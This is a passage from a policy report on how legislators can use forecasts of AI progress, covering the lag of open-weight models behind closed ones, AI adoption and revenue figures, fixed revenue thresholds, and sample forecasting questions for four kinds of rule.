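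Private tests can also make the lag look too long. Some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results. For a law about dangerous capabilities, the longer estimates from private tests are probably more accurate, though a cautious drafter would also check that the law works if the lag is four months.

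In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, objects to treating the gap as one number. He argues that the tasks the industry cares about change every 12 to 18 months, and that an average hides which tasks open-weight models have caught up on. SemiAnalysis likewise divides the gap's history into eras, each with its own benchmarks.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the model unsettled policymakers who had taken comfort in estimates of a 6–12 month lead. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind on hacking. The most capable models gained full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while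 Kimi K3 did so in none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. Still, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

People also disagree about how the followers keep up. A common explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder raised it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's uneven results. Lambert thinks people give distillation too much credit. Leading US labs pay enormous sums for practice environments, where models attempt tasks and get automatic feedback, and their followers buy the same environments later at a steep discount. If Lambert is right, stopping outsiders from copying closed models' outputs might hardly change the lag. However, Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle in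 fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more private than it is for computer code.

All these figures also leave out models that laboratories have not released. Epoch AI and Raschka both say that private closed models may be further ahead. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, the measured lag can shrink even though the company's real lead has not, because open-weight models keep improving while the best released closed model stays the same. A drafter who wants to cover internal use should therefore expect closed models to have a capability some time before any public measurement shows it.

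### Forecasts of the lag

Very few people have published forecasts of the lag, and those below are closer to passing remarks than to the scored forecasts available for benchmarks.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the frontier and thought the gap could shrink if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but the best Llama 4 model scored 133.5 on Epoch AI's index, below the 136.2 of a DeepSeek model that had come out 12 days earlier. Open-weight models did get closer to the frontier, but mainly because of Chinese companies.

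Dborin (2026) made the most precise forecast, partly as a joke, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On 22 June 2026, he drew a trend line through open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. He then did the same for 18 measures from the same firm and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. The trend line was therefore three months too low and the flat average almost two months too high, though the comparison is rough because the index changed.

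Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk in June that the company's GLM models would reach "Mythos class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nobody wrote resolution criteria for the forecast, so whether it has come true depends on what "Mythos class" means. GLM-5.3 reached it about four months early if the term means building software attacks unaided, but the forecast may still be open if it means matching Mythos Preview in every area.

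Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) imply that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months, though the report makes no forecast itself. Using METR's time horizons, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, with horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But in METR's November data, the recent doubling time was about 3.6 months, and if closed models keep up that pace, open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months will not catch up. AISI rightly warns that its own measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps of April 2026.

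### What could change it

Developers can stop publishing weights or delay their release. Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a hosted service in April 2026, after years of open Llama releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work before publishing them, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that vetted security partners took part in that testing. Other companies are becoming more open, such as Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

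The lag stays short as long as one capable developer keeps publishing. On 3 December, Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag would have been about six months if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing before Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals came out, but it would still have been about three months if every American developer had stopped.

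That limits what an American law could do alone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Limits on computing power would have to be severe to keep open-weight models from catching up. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twelfth to a ninth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's index score less than six months after GPT-5 was released. Epoch AI's estimates for the other leading open-weight models of late 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, are between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. All of these open-weight models are below the EU's threshold.

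### A duty that starts after 18 months

Suppose a legislature passes a law that requires providers to monitor users for attempts to build software attacks, and the duty starts 18 months later. A closed model gains the capability to build these attacks in month 6, and open-weight models follow 4 to 10 months later, between months 10 and 16. By the time the duty starts, anyone has been able to download a capable model for two to eight months. Even if providers comply fully, attackers will avoid the monitoring by using open-weight models.

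If the closed model arrives in month c, the duty starts later, in month s, and open-weight models lag the closed model by L months, the duty has force over that capability for c + L − s months. If the result is zero or less, the duty never has force over it. If c is 6 and s is 18, the lag would have to exceed 12 months for the duty to have any force, and all the recent estimates are shorter than that.

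| Closed model gains the capability | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | none | none | none |
| Month 12 | none | 1 month | 4 months |
| Month 16 | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Month 18 or later | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Once the duty is in force, it covers each new capability for the whole lag. The legislature loses control mostly over capabilities that arrive after the law passes but before it takes effect, so forecasting when the closed model will arrive matters as much as forecasting the lag.

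The dates of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 fit the example closely. If a law with an 18-month delay had passed in October 2025, its duty would start in April 2027. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in month 6 of that delay, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around month 10. For the duty to apply to this capability before the weights came out, the law would have had to pass by February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

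## How fast AI is adopted

A law can regulate an employer that uses an AI model to sort job applications, or a bank that uses the model to refuse loans, even after the developer has published its weights. Lawmakers writing such rules need to forecast adoption, meaning how many people and organisations will use AI, how much they will use it and for what.

### Why adoption matters to a rule on uses

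Suppose a state has 100,000 employers and requires each one that screens applicants with AI to get a $2,000 bias audit every year. If 4% of employers screen with AI, the audits cost $8 million a year. If 25% do, they cost $50 million, and the rule protects many more applicants. Lawmakers might need to exempt small firms at 25%, though the exemption might be pointless at 4%.

Rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, place duties on the few companies that run them. If the number of users grows from one million to fifty million, the rules protect far more people without costing much more.

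Wider adoption also makes late changes harder, as Collingridge warned. A school can easily drop a marking program in its first term, but not after it has cut teachers' marking hours. A bank that has laid off its loan officers can't return to human decisions within a month.

### What each measure counts

In a hypothetical town with ten firms, nine have 10 workers each and don't use AI. The other has 910 workers, of whom 300 use AI for one hour of a 40-hour week. So 10% of firms use AI, 91% of workers have an employer that uses it, 30% of workers use it themselves, and AI assists 0.75% of work hours. All four figures are correct, and a journalist could call any of them the adoption rate.

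The main official source on American firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. The consultancy Kent Applied reproduces the latest results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the rate, weighting each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with surveys of workers and executives. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) covers a Census survey of households, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) covers commercial measures.

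| Measure | Value | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same measure a year earlier | 17.3% | To 16 November 2025 | Kent Applied |
| US businesses using AI, in proportion to workforce | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
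| US workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% | November 2025 | Allen |
| US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| US adults with an AI user in the household | 57% | June 2025 | USAFacts |
| Customers of Ramp, a business payments platform, that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |

Companies' own user counts are global and include people who pay nothing. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Adding these figures would double-count the many people who use both, and the monthly figure includes people who open the app only once a month.

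Weighting firms by number of employees closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18% of firms at the end of 2025 and 78% of workers. Allen thinks the choice to count firms or workers explains most of the gap, because the largest firms employ the most people and use AI the most. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census Bureau's firms this way, the rate rose only from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap probably depends on who answers and what they count as use. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI, while about one in ten respondents to the Census survey don't know whether theirs does.

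Some published descriptions make the confusion worse. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that "more than half of all businesses" paid for an AI product, but the figure comes from Ramp's customers. The Census rate for the same month was about 24%.

Firm size matters a great deal for a hiring rule. Firms with at least 250 workers are 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of employment, according to Allen's figures. A rule that exempted firms with fewer than 50 workers would exempt 95% of firms and still cover 73% of jobs. It would also cover the firms most likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census data by firm size and finds that about 41% of firms with 250 or more workers used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

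Adoption also varies by sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail in the spring of 2026. A rule on AI in credit would immediately affect a larger share of its industry than a rule on AI in shops. The Bureau now asks about AI use in 15 business functions, including human resources. A committee working on a hiring rule should start with the human resources figure, because a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements has no AI hiring tool to audit.

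### When the question changes

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, the measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). That change in wording would have triggered a statutory duty set to start once 15% of businesses use AI.

In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again and began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The change seems to have made little difference to the national rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

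Short runs of data can mislead even when the question's wording stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Under the broader question, use among those companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

### What firms expected and what they did

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, so their forecasts can be scored. The bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported that 6.5% expected to. The table compares this forecast and later ones with the AI use that businesses went on to report.

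| When the Bureau asked | Expected to use AI within six months | Used AI about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 6.5% | about 5% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 20.6% to 21.8% |
| Early May 2026 | at most 23% | 25.0% |

The 2023 forecast was much too high. Allen's figures imply that about 5.7% of businesses used AI in September 2024, so a year after the forecast, use still had not reached the level firms had expected in six months. A forecast of no change would have been slightly more accurate.

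*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, describes a "learning curve" in which adoption was slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and then close to expectations. The bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average miss within 2 percentage points, but a 2-point miss is a 40% error when only 5% of firms use AI.

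Firms may not have learned much about forecasting their AI use. In each of the three rounds with a figure for current use, they expected use to rise by about 3 or 4 points over the next six months. Actual growth over the following six months rose from roughly 1 point in 2023 to 3 points in early 2026 and 5 points by November. Firms that always expect to add 3 or 4 points will look accurate whenever growth is close to that. Highfill and Samuels want a longer series before they call the improvement a trend.

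Firms' expectations may be more useful as an early warning. EIG, a US think tank, noticed that expected AI use began to climb in August 2024 while current use continued on its earlier trend, and that growth in current use sped up about six months later. A committee could watch for a similar rise in expected use without relying on the exact figure firms predict.

Forecasts of AI use can be accurate nationally but wrong for the sectors that lawmakers most want to regulate. TechInformed, a trade site, reports that firms in finance and insurance and in professional services underestimated how much their AI use would grow between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A credit rule based on those firms' plans would have assumed too little AI use.

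Most laws also take much longer than six months to start. The share of businesses using AI rose by 7.7 percentage points in the year to November 2026, or by a factor of 1.45. For a rule that begins in November 2028, adding 7.7 points a year gives 40% of businesses, and multiplying by 1.45 a year gives 52%. One year of data under a consistent question isn't enough to tell which method is better.

### Revenue and public concern

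AI Digest's readers made mostly good forecasts of benchmark results for 2025, but did worse on the two questions about AI's place in society. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is recent revenue, often for the last month, scaled up to a full year.

Epoch AI considers several explanations. Respondents might have confused annualized revenue with total 2025 revenue, which is lower for a growing company. But of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used annualized figures and only two clearly used full-year ones. The survey also gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year.

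The old starting value can't account for the whole error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

But respondents overestimated public concern. The survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% when they answered. Their median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some respondents with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to capture public attention. Epoch AI suspects that others just picked a round number.

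The question counts only people who name AI as their top concern, so it leaves out those who worry about AI but name inflation or immigration first. Even so, the forecasting error matters to a legislature that plans to pass a weak rule now and strengthen it once voters demand it. In 2025, AI revenue grew almost fivefold, but AI remained the top concern of fewer than 1% of Americans.

### Forecasts that are still open

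The median expert on the LEAP panel expected generative AI to assist about 18% of US work hours by 2030. That would average 7.2 hours per worker in a 40-hour week. Workers who use AI would each have to use it for almost 18 hours a week if they made up 41% of the workforce, as in November 2025, or nine hours if they made up 80%.

Current use is well below that. Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries reported using AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). Assisted hours may also become a less informative measure, because they could stay low while AI does a great deal of the work. For example, if an AI agent works unattended on something that would have taken a person a week, the person may record only the ten minutes spent giving instructions.

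For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They also asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They told respondents that these scenarios described what AI could do by 2030, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use.

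Economists gave, on average, a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of only 2.5%, a little above the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. Economists gave slow adoption as one reason, along with an ageing population and limits on infrastructure. Even if progress was rapid, they expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050.

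None of these forecasts has reached its resolution date. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. So even if a committee agreed on when human-level AI will arrive, it would still have to resolve most of its disagreement about jobs.

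### What happens to a fixed revenue test

SB 53's most extensive duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If a developer's annualized revenue is $100 million and multiplies by 4.8 each year, as the leading companies' revenue did in 2025, it passes $500 million after ln(5) ÷ ln(4.8) = 1.03 years.

The law's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, however, so the duties start later. If a developer's annualized revenue is $100 million on 1 January 2027 and grows smoothly at that rate, the developer takes in about $240 million during 2027 and $1.16 billion during 2028. It first meets the test on 1 January 2029, when its annualized revenue is already $2.3 billion.

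| Growth in revenue per year | Annualized revenue passes $500 million | Test first applies | Annualized revenue by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | after 28 months | after 36 months | $0.8 billion |
| 3.1 times | after 17 months | after 24 months | $1.0 billion |
| 4.8 times | after 12 months | after 24 months | $2.3 billion |
| 7.5 times | after 10 months | after 24 months | $5.6 billion |

The 3.1 is OpenAI and Anthropic's combined growth in 2024, and the 7.5 is their combined annual rate for the first part of 2026, both from You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI’s most important number*. The faster a developer grows, the larger it is when the test detects it. Most small developers will not grow this fast, though. According to You and Bye, every other company devoted to building models was below $1 billion a year when last measured.

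The $500 million threshold has also shrunk relative to the revenue of the largest AI companies. It was about a thirteenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the start of 2025, and less than a two-hundredth by August 2026. The threshold used to separate large AI companies from small ones, but it now mostly separates companies with an established product from those without one.

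Accounting methods can determine whether a developer near a revenue threshold meets it. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. If two developers each sell $600 million of access this way and keep 75%, the one using Anthropic's method reports $600 million and the one using OpenAI's reports $450 million, so only the first would meet a threshold set between those amounts. A statute can avoid this by stating which method applies.

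### Whether usefulness trails capability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Surveys of businesses support this. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of businesses that answered a Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

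Revenue suggests the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Some of that spending may be experimental or wasted, but customers would be unlikely to keep increasing it at that rate if they got nothing from AI.

Growth has since slowed but is still fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when it rose 144%. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, so use grew faster than revenue.

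Both kinds of evidence are consistent with a fairly small group of customers using AI very heavily. You and Bye suggest that coding agents drove much of the growth in 2026. The share of American businesses using AI rose by less than half in a year, while the two companies' revenue more than tripled in about eight months. The comparison is loose because the revenue also comes from consumers and other countries, but much of the growth probably came from customers spending more.

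Revenue would therefore be a poor guide for rules about hiring or schools. Three-quarters of American businesses had not reported using AI for anything in the previous two weeks, so $105 billion in revenue does not mean that AI already screens most job applicants. Patel's view is closer to the truth for the typical employer, and the revenue evidence is more relevant to rules about AI developers.

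Adoption can also keep rising even if AI models stop improving. According to You and Bye, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, as more people took up the existing ones. A legislator who doubts every forecast of more powerful AI should still expect a rule on AI in hiring or credit to cover more firms when it takes effect than it would today.

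## Which questions matter most for which kind of rule

A committee drafting a single bill can't get careful forecasts of all five quantities, and it rarely needs them. Leicht complains in *Powerless Predictions* that sophisticated forecasts of AI progress have hardly influenced policy, because very few people work out what a prediction implies for a particular proposal. A committee can start by identifying the questions whose plausible answers would lead it to word the bill differently.

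### The importance test

Lawmakers can use the low and high values of a forecast to estimate the earliest and latest dates when a rule would stop fitting. They can then compare those dates with the next date an amended law could take effect. If a review in 2029 would lead to amendments that take effect in 2031, the date to use is 2031.

- If the rule still fits on that date under both values, the question can wait.
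- If it still fits under one value but fails earlier under the other, the question matters.
- If it fails earlier under both values, the committee should rewrite the rule now. A better forecast might help it choose the new wording, but it already knows enough to reject the old.

Suppose a transparency duty applies to every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and lawmakers can next change the law in January 2029. The duty is no longer suitable once it covers more models than the agency can supervise. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, about 10 models are above the threshold at the start of 2027 and 61 at the start of 2030. In its aggressive scenario, there are about 80 and 528 on those dates.

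| Models the agency can supervise | Too many models, conservative scenario | Too many models, aggressive scenario | What the committee should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | by January 2027 | by January 2027 | rewrite the rule or enlarge the agency |
| 60 | around January 2030 | by January 2027 | get a better forecast |
| 600 | after January 2030 | after January 2030 | keep the rule for now |

The revision date affects the result as much as the forecast does. If the law couldn't change until 2031, an agency able to handle 60 models would have too many in both scenarios, so the committee would know without further forecasting that the threshold was too low. If the agency could handle 600, the committee would probably start to need a forecast.

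The test also depends on a realistic forecast range. Broad panels have mostly predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did, so a committee should move the early end of a capability forecast earlier before running the test.

### What a forecast is worth

The importance test shows whether an answer would change the rule, but not how much the change would be worth. Decision analysts measure that with the value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice with the information minus the expected result of the best choice without it. *Value-of-Information*, a short Stanford explainer, notes that information has no value if it will not change your decision.

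In a hypothetical example, a legislature can afford one of two measures against AI-assisted break-ins. It can make providers of hosted models monitor their users, or it can pay to repair vulnerable public software. Monitoring prevents much more damage if open-weight models take a long time to catch up with hosted ones. The legislature thinks a long lag and a short one are equally likely.

| Measure | Damage prevented if the lag is long | Damage prevented if the lag is short | Expected value |
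|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $300 million | $40 million | $170 million |
| Repair | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |

Without a forecast, the legislature should choose monitoring. A perfect forecast would let it choose monitoring if the lag were long and repair if it were short, for an average of $225 million. That forecast is therefore worth $55 million.

Real forecasts are worth less because they are sometimes wrong. If the forecasters are right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, their forecast is worth $29 million. At 60% accuracy, it is worth $3 million. Below about 58%, it is worth nothing, because the legislature should choose monitoring whatever they predict.

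Now suppose monitoring would prevent $160 million of damage even with a short lag. The legislature is just as unsure about the lag as before, but monitoring is the better choice either way, so even a perfect forecast of the lag is worth nothing because it would not change the bill.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a related measure to look for better forecasting questions. They asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions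 that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

One of the better questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction by an average of 3.55%, compared with 0.13% for a popular question about compute restrictions. These results come from only eight people, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less.

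Legislators would also need to judge questions against a different outcome. McCaslin and colleagues measured changes in belief about extinction, and a question can change that belief a great deal without affecting any bill. Their highest-scoring question was about AI causing deaths on a large scale, so a "yes" would come too late for a law meant to prevent them. Sempere raises the same problem about many of the most important AI questions. A committee could use the interview method with a nearer outcome, such as whether its rule will become outdated before the next revision.

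### Four rules and five quantities

The table ranks the five quantities for each of four kinds of rule, with 1 as the most important. The ranking is this report's own analysis, based on applying the importance test to the ranges in the earlier sections. The lower-ranked quantities are often close in importance.

| Quantity | Transparency duty above 10^26 FLOP | Safeguard duty on providers of hosted models | Limit on AI in hiring | Ban on a specific dangerous capability |
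|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Capability arrival | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Price | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Open-weight lag | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

For the transparency duty, training compute matters most because it determines how many models the duty covers. Capability arrival comes second because developers may reach worrying capabilities with less compute than the threshold. Estimates of how long it takes before a given model can be matched with a tenth of its compute range from 15 months to 3.9 years. A law that can change after two years could therefore be updated in time under the slow estimate but not under the fast one. The open-weight lag matters less than it seems to, because the leading open-weight models of late 2025 used far less than 10^26 FLOP. A committee that wants to cover such models needs different wording whether the lag is four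 months or ten.

**The safeguard duty.** The most important question for this rule is when a capability will arrive, followed by how long the lag will be. With an 18-month delay and a lag of 4 to 10 months, the exact lag determines whether the duty ever has force over a capability only if a closed model gains that capability between months 8 and 14. Forecasts of a capability's arrival often differ by years, far more than this six-month window. Price comes third because it affects how many people could misuse the hosted model.

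For the **hiring limit**, adoption matters most. Suppose a state has 100,000 employers, its auditors can inspect 45,000 a year, and every employer that uses AI uses it for hiring, which certainly overstates the number. If the share of employers using AI starts at the November 2026 level of 25% and grows by 7.7 percentage points a year, the auditors run out of capacity in mid-2029. If it grows by a factor of 1.45 a year, they run out in mid-2028. Lawmakers who can next change the law in January 2029 need to know which is right, because only the faster growth would exhaust the auditors' capacity before then. Price matters second most, because cheaper tools lead smaller employers to adopt AI. Training compute hardly matters, since software that sorts CVs can run on a small model.

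Legislators have more time to correct a hiring rule than a security rule. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that policies on jobs can respond to effects already observed, provided governments build the means of responding in advance. For a hiring rule, that would mean training auditors before most employers need one.

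**The capability ban.** Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Questions about adoption therefore matter least for this kind of rule. They recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared does far more harm than building tests too early. They also acknowledge the objection that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, while some of the resulting losses, such as research that nobody attempts, are impossible to count.

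There is a strong case for starting a narrow ban early, because it restricts very little until a model comes close to the capability. The ban could start at once whether forecasters expect the capability in 2027 or 2035. The question of when the capability will arrive still ranks first, because the committee has to choose a test that defines the capability and have it ready in time. For biological risk, a ban tied to OpenAI's own grade would have started in 2025, but one tied to the laboratory trial with novices would not.

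### Specimen questions

A committee could give forecasters questions like these.

| Rule | Question | Data source | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | Will at least 60 models released by 31 December 2028 have used more than 10^26 FLOP? | Epoch AI's model database | Use central estimates. Count a modified version separately only if the modification used over a third of the original compute. If the database is more than six months out of date, use the regulator's count. |
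| Transparency duty | By 31 December 2027, will a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP match the best model available on 1 January 2027? | Epoch Capabilities Index and Epoch AI's compute estimates | Take both scores from the same version of the index. Exclude models with no compute estimate. |
| Safeguard duty | By 1 July 2028, will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any model? | METR's published results | Use the central estimate and include unreleased models. A finding that the horizon exceeds 40 hours but is too long to measure counts as "yes". |
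| Safeguard duty | By 1 July 2027, will an open-weight model match the hacking ability of the best closed model available on 1 January 2027? | CAISI's evaluations | Anyone must be able to download the weights. Use central estimates. If CAISI has not published both results by 1 October 2027, use AISI's. |
| Safeguard duty | By 1 January 2029, will the cost of matching the best score of 1 January 2027 on a named benchmark fall by at least 90%? | Epoch AI's cost data | Use the list-price cost of running the whole benchmark. Ignore temporary discounts. |
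| Hiring limit | In the last survey of 2028, will at least 20% of US businesses report using AI in human resources? | Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Use the published national share. The question is void if the Bureau changes the wording without publishing comparable figures. |
| Capability ban | By 31 December 2028, will a published trial find that AI help at least doubles the share of novices who complete a core set of biology tasks? | Scientific papers and preprints | The trial must randomly assign at least 300 novices, include a group without AI, and have a 95% interval that excludes no effect. The question is void if nobody publishes such a trial. |

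The price question uses 90% because that figure separates the competing estimates. A 1.7-fold annual decline would cut the cost by 65% in two years, and a 5-fold annual decline by 96%. In the biology question, the rule about missing trials stops a committee from treating a lack of research as evidence of safety.

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a probability alone does not show what a policy would change. They recommend conditional questions, so a committee might ask for one forecast that assumes its bill passes and another that assumes it fails. But Sempere points out that if a high forecast of harm leads people to prevent the harm, the forecast looks wrong, and nobody can score a forecast that assumed no action. The compute and adoption questions mostly avoid this problem, because one state's bill would hardly affect the national or global figures.

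A badly worded question can mislead a committee by decades. A committee that asks "When will AI be able to do people's work?" could get either of two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor." According to Sarma and colleagues, the later date also requires businesses to put the machines to use, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 69 years. They also report that asking about the same definition in different ways can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

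A legislator who saw only the 2116 figure could conclude that rules on automated hiring can wait until the next century, although many employers may already use AI to screen applicants. The human resources question in the table avoids this problem by naming the activity and the survey. When no single measure captures a concept, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions. This takes more work, but it would show the committee whether the answer depends on the wording.

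### Provisions that need few forecasts

Some provisions pass the importance test under almost any forecast. A law that protects employees who report dangers can use the same words whether the largest training run uses 10^26 or 10^29 FLOP, and whether a task costs $50,000 or $5. But the law does need a forecast if it protects only employees of developers above a compute threshold.

Incident reporting also depends on events rather than predictions, as long as the law defines an incident broadly. A narrower definition can include a forecast. For example, SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so its drafters had to assume that the incidents worth reporting would hurt somebody.

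A general duty of care requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It isn't tied to a model size or benchmark, so what it requires can change as the technology does.

Sarma and colleagues would add public investment in technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate models, which they consider useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Leicht gives advocacy groups almost the opposite advice, which is that each should bet on one narrow prediction, such as that job losses will come before catastrophic misuse, and prepare for the political opening it would create. Many would fail, but some would be ready. That may work for a collection of organisations, but a legislature usually passes one law for everybody and can't spread its risk in this way.

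### Should lawmakers write only general duties?

Economic theory gives some support to waiting longer before enacting a more precise rule. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) compares a new law to an investment because its benefits are uncertain, lawmakers can postpone it, and they can't recover the cost of making it if it turns out to be useless. Waiting brings more information but gives up the law's benefits in the meantime. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) finds that waiting is worth more when the rule is more precise. A legislature that needs to act soon can therefore reduce the risk of obsolescence by writing a less precise rule.

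*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this for frontier AI. Regulators would begin mostly with broad principles, such as that systems should be "safe and secure", watch closely how developers apply them, and quickly build their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. But the paper also recommends some specific rules from the start, and says that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if its assumptions are wrong. Those assumptions include that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

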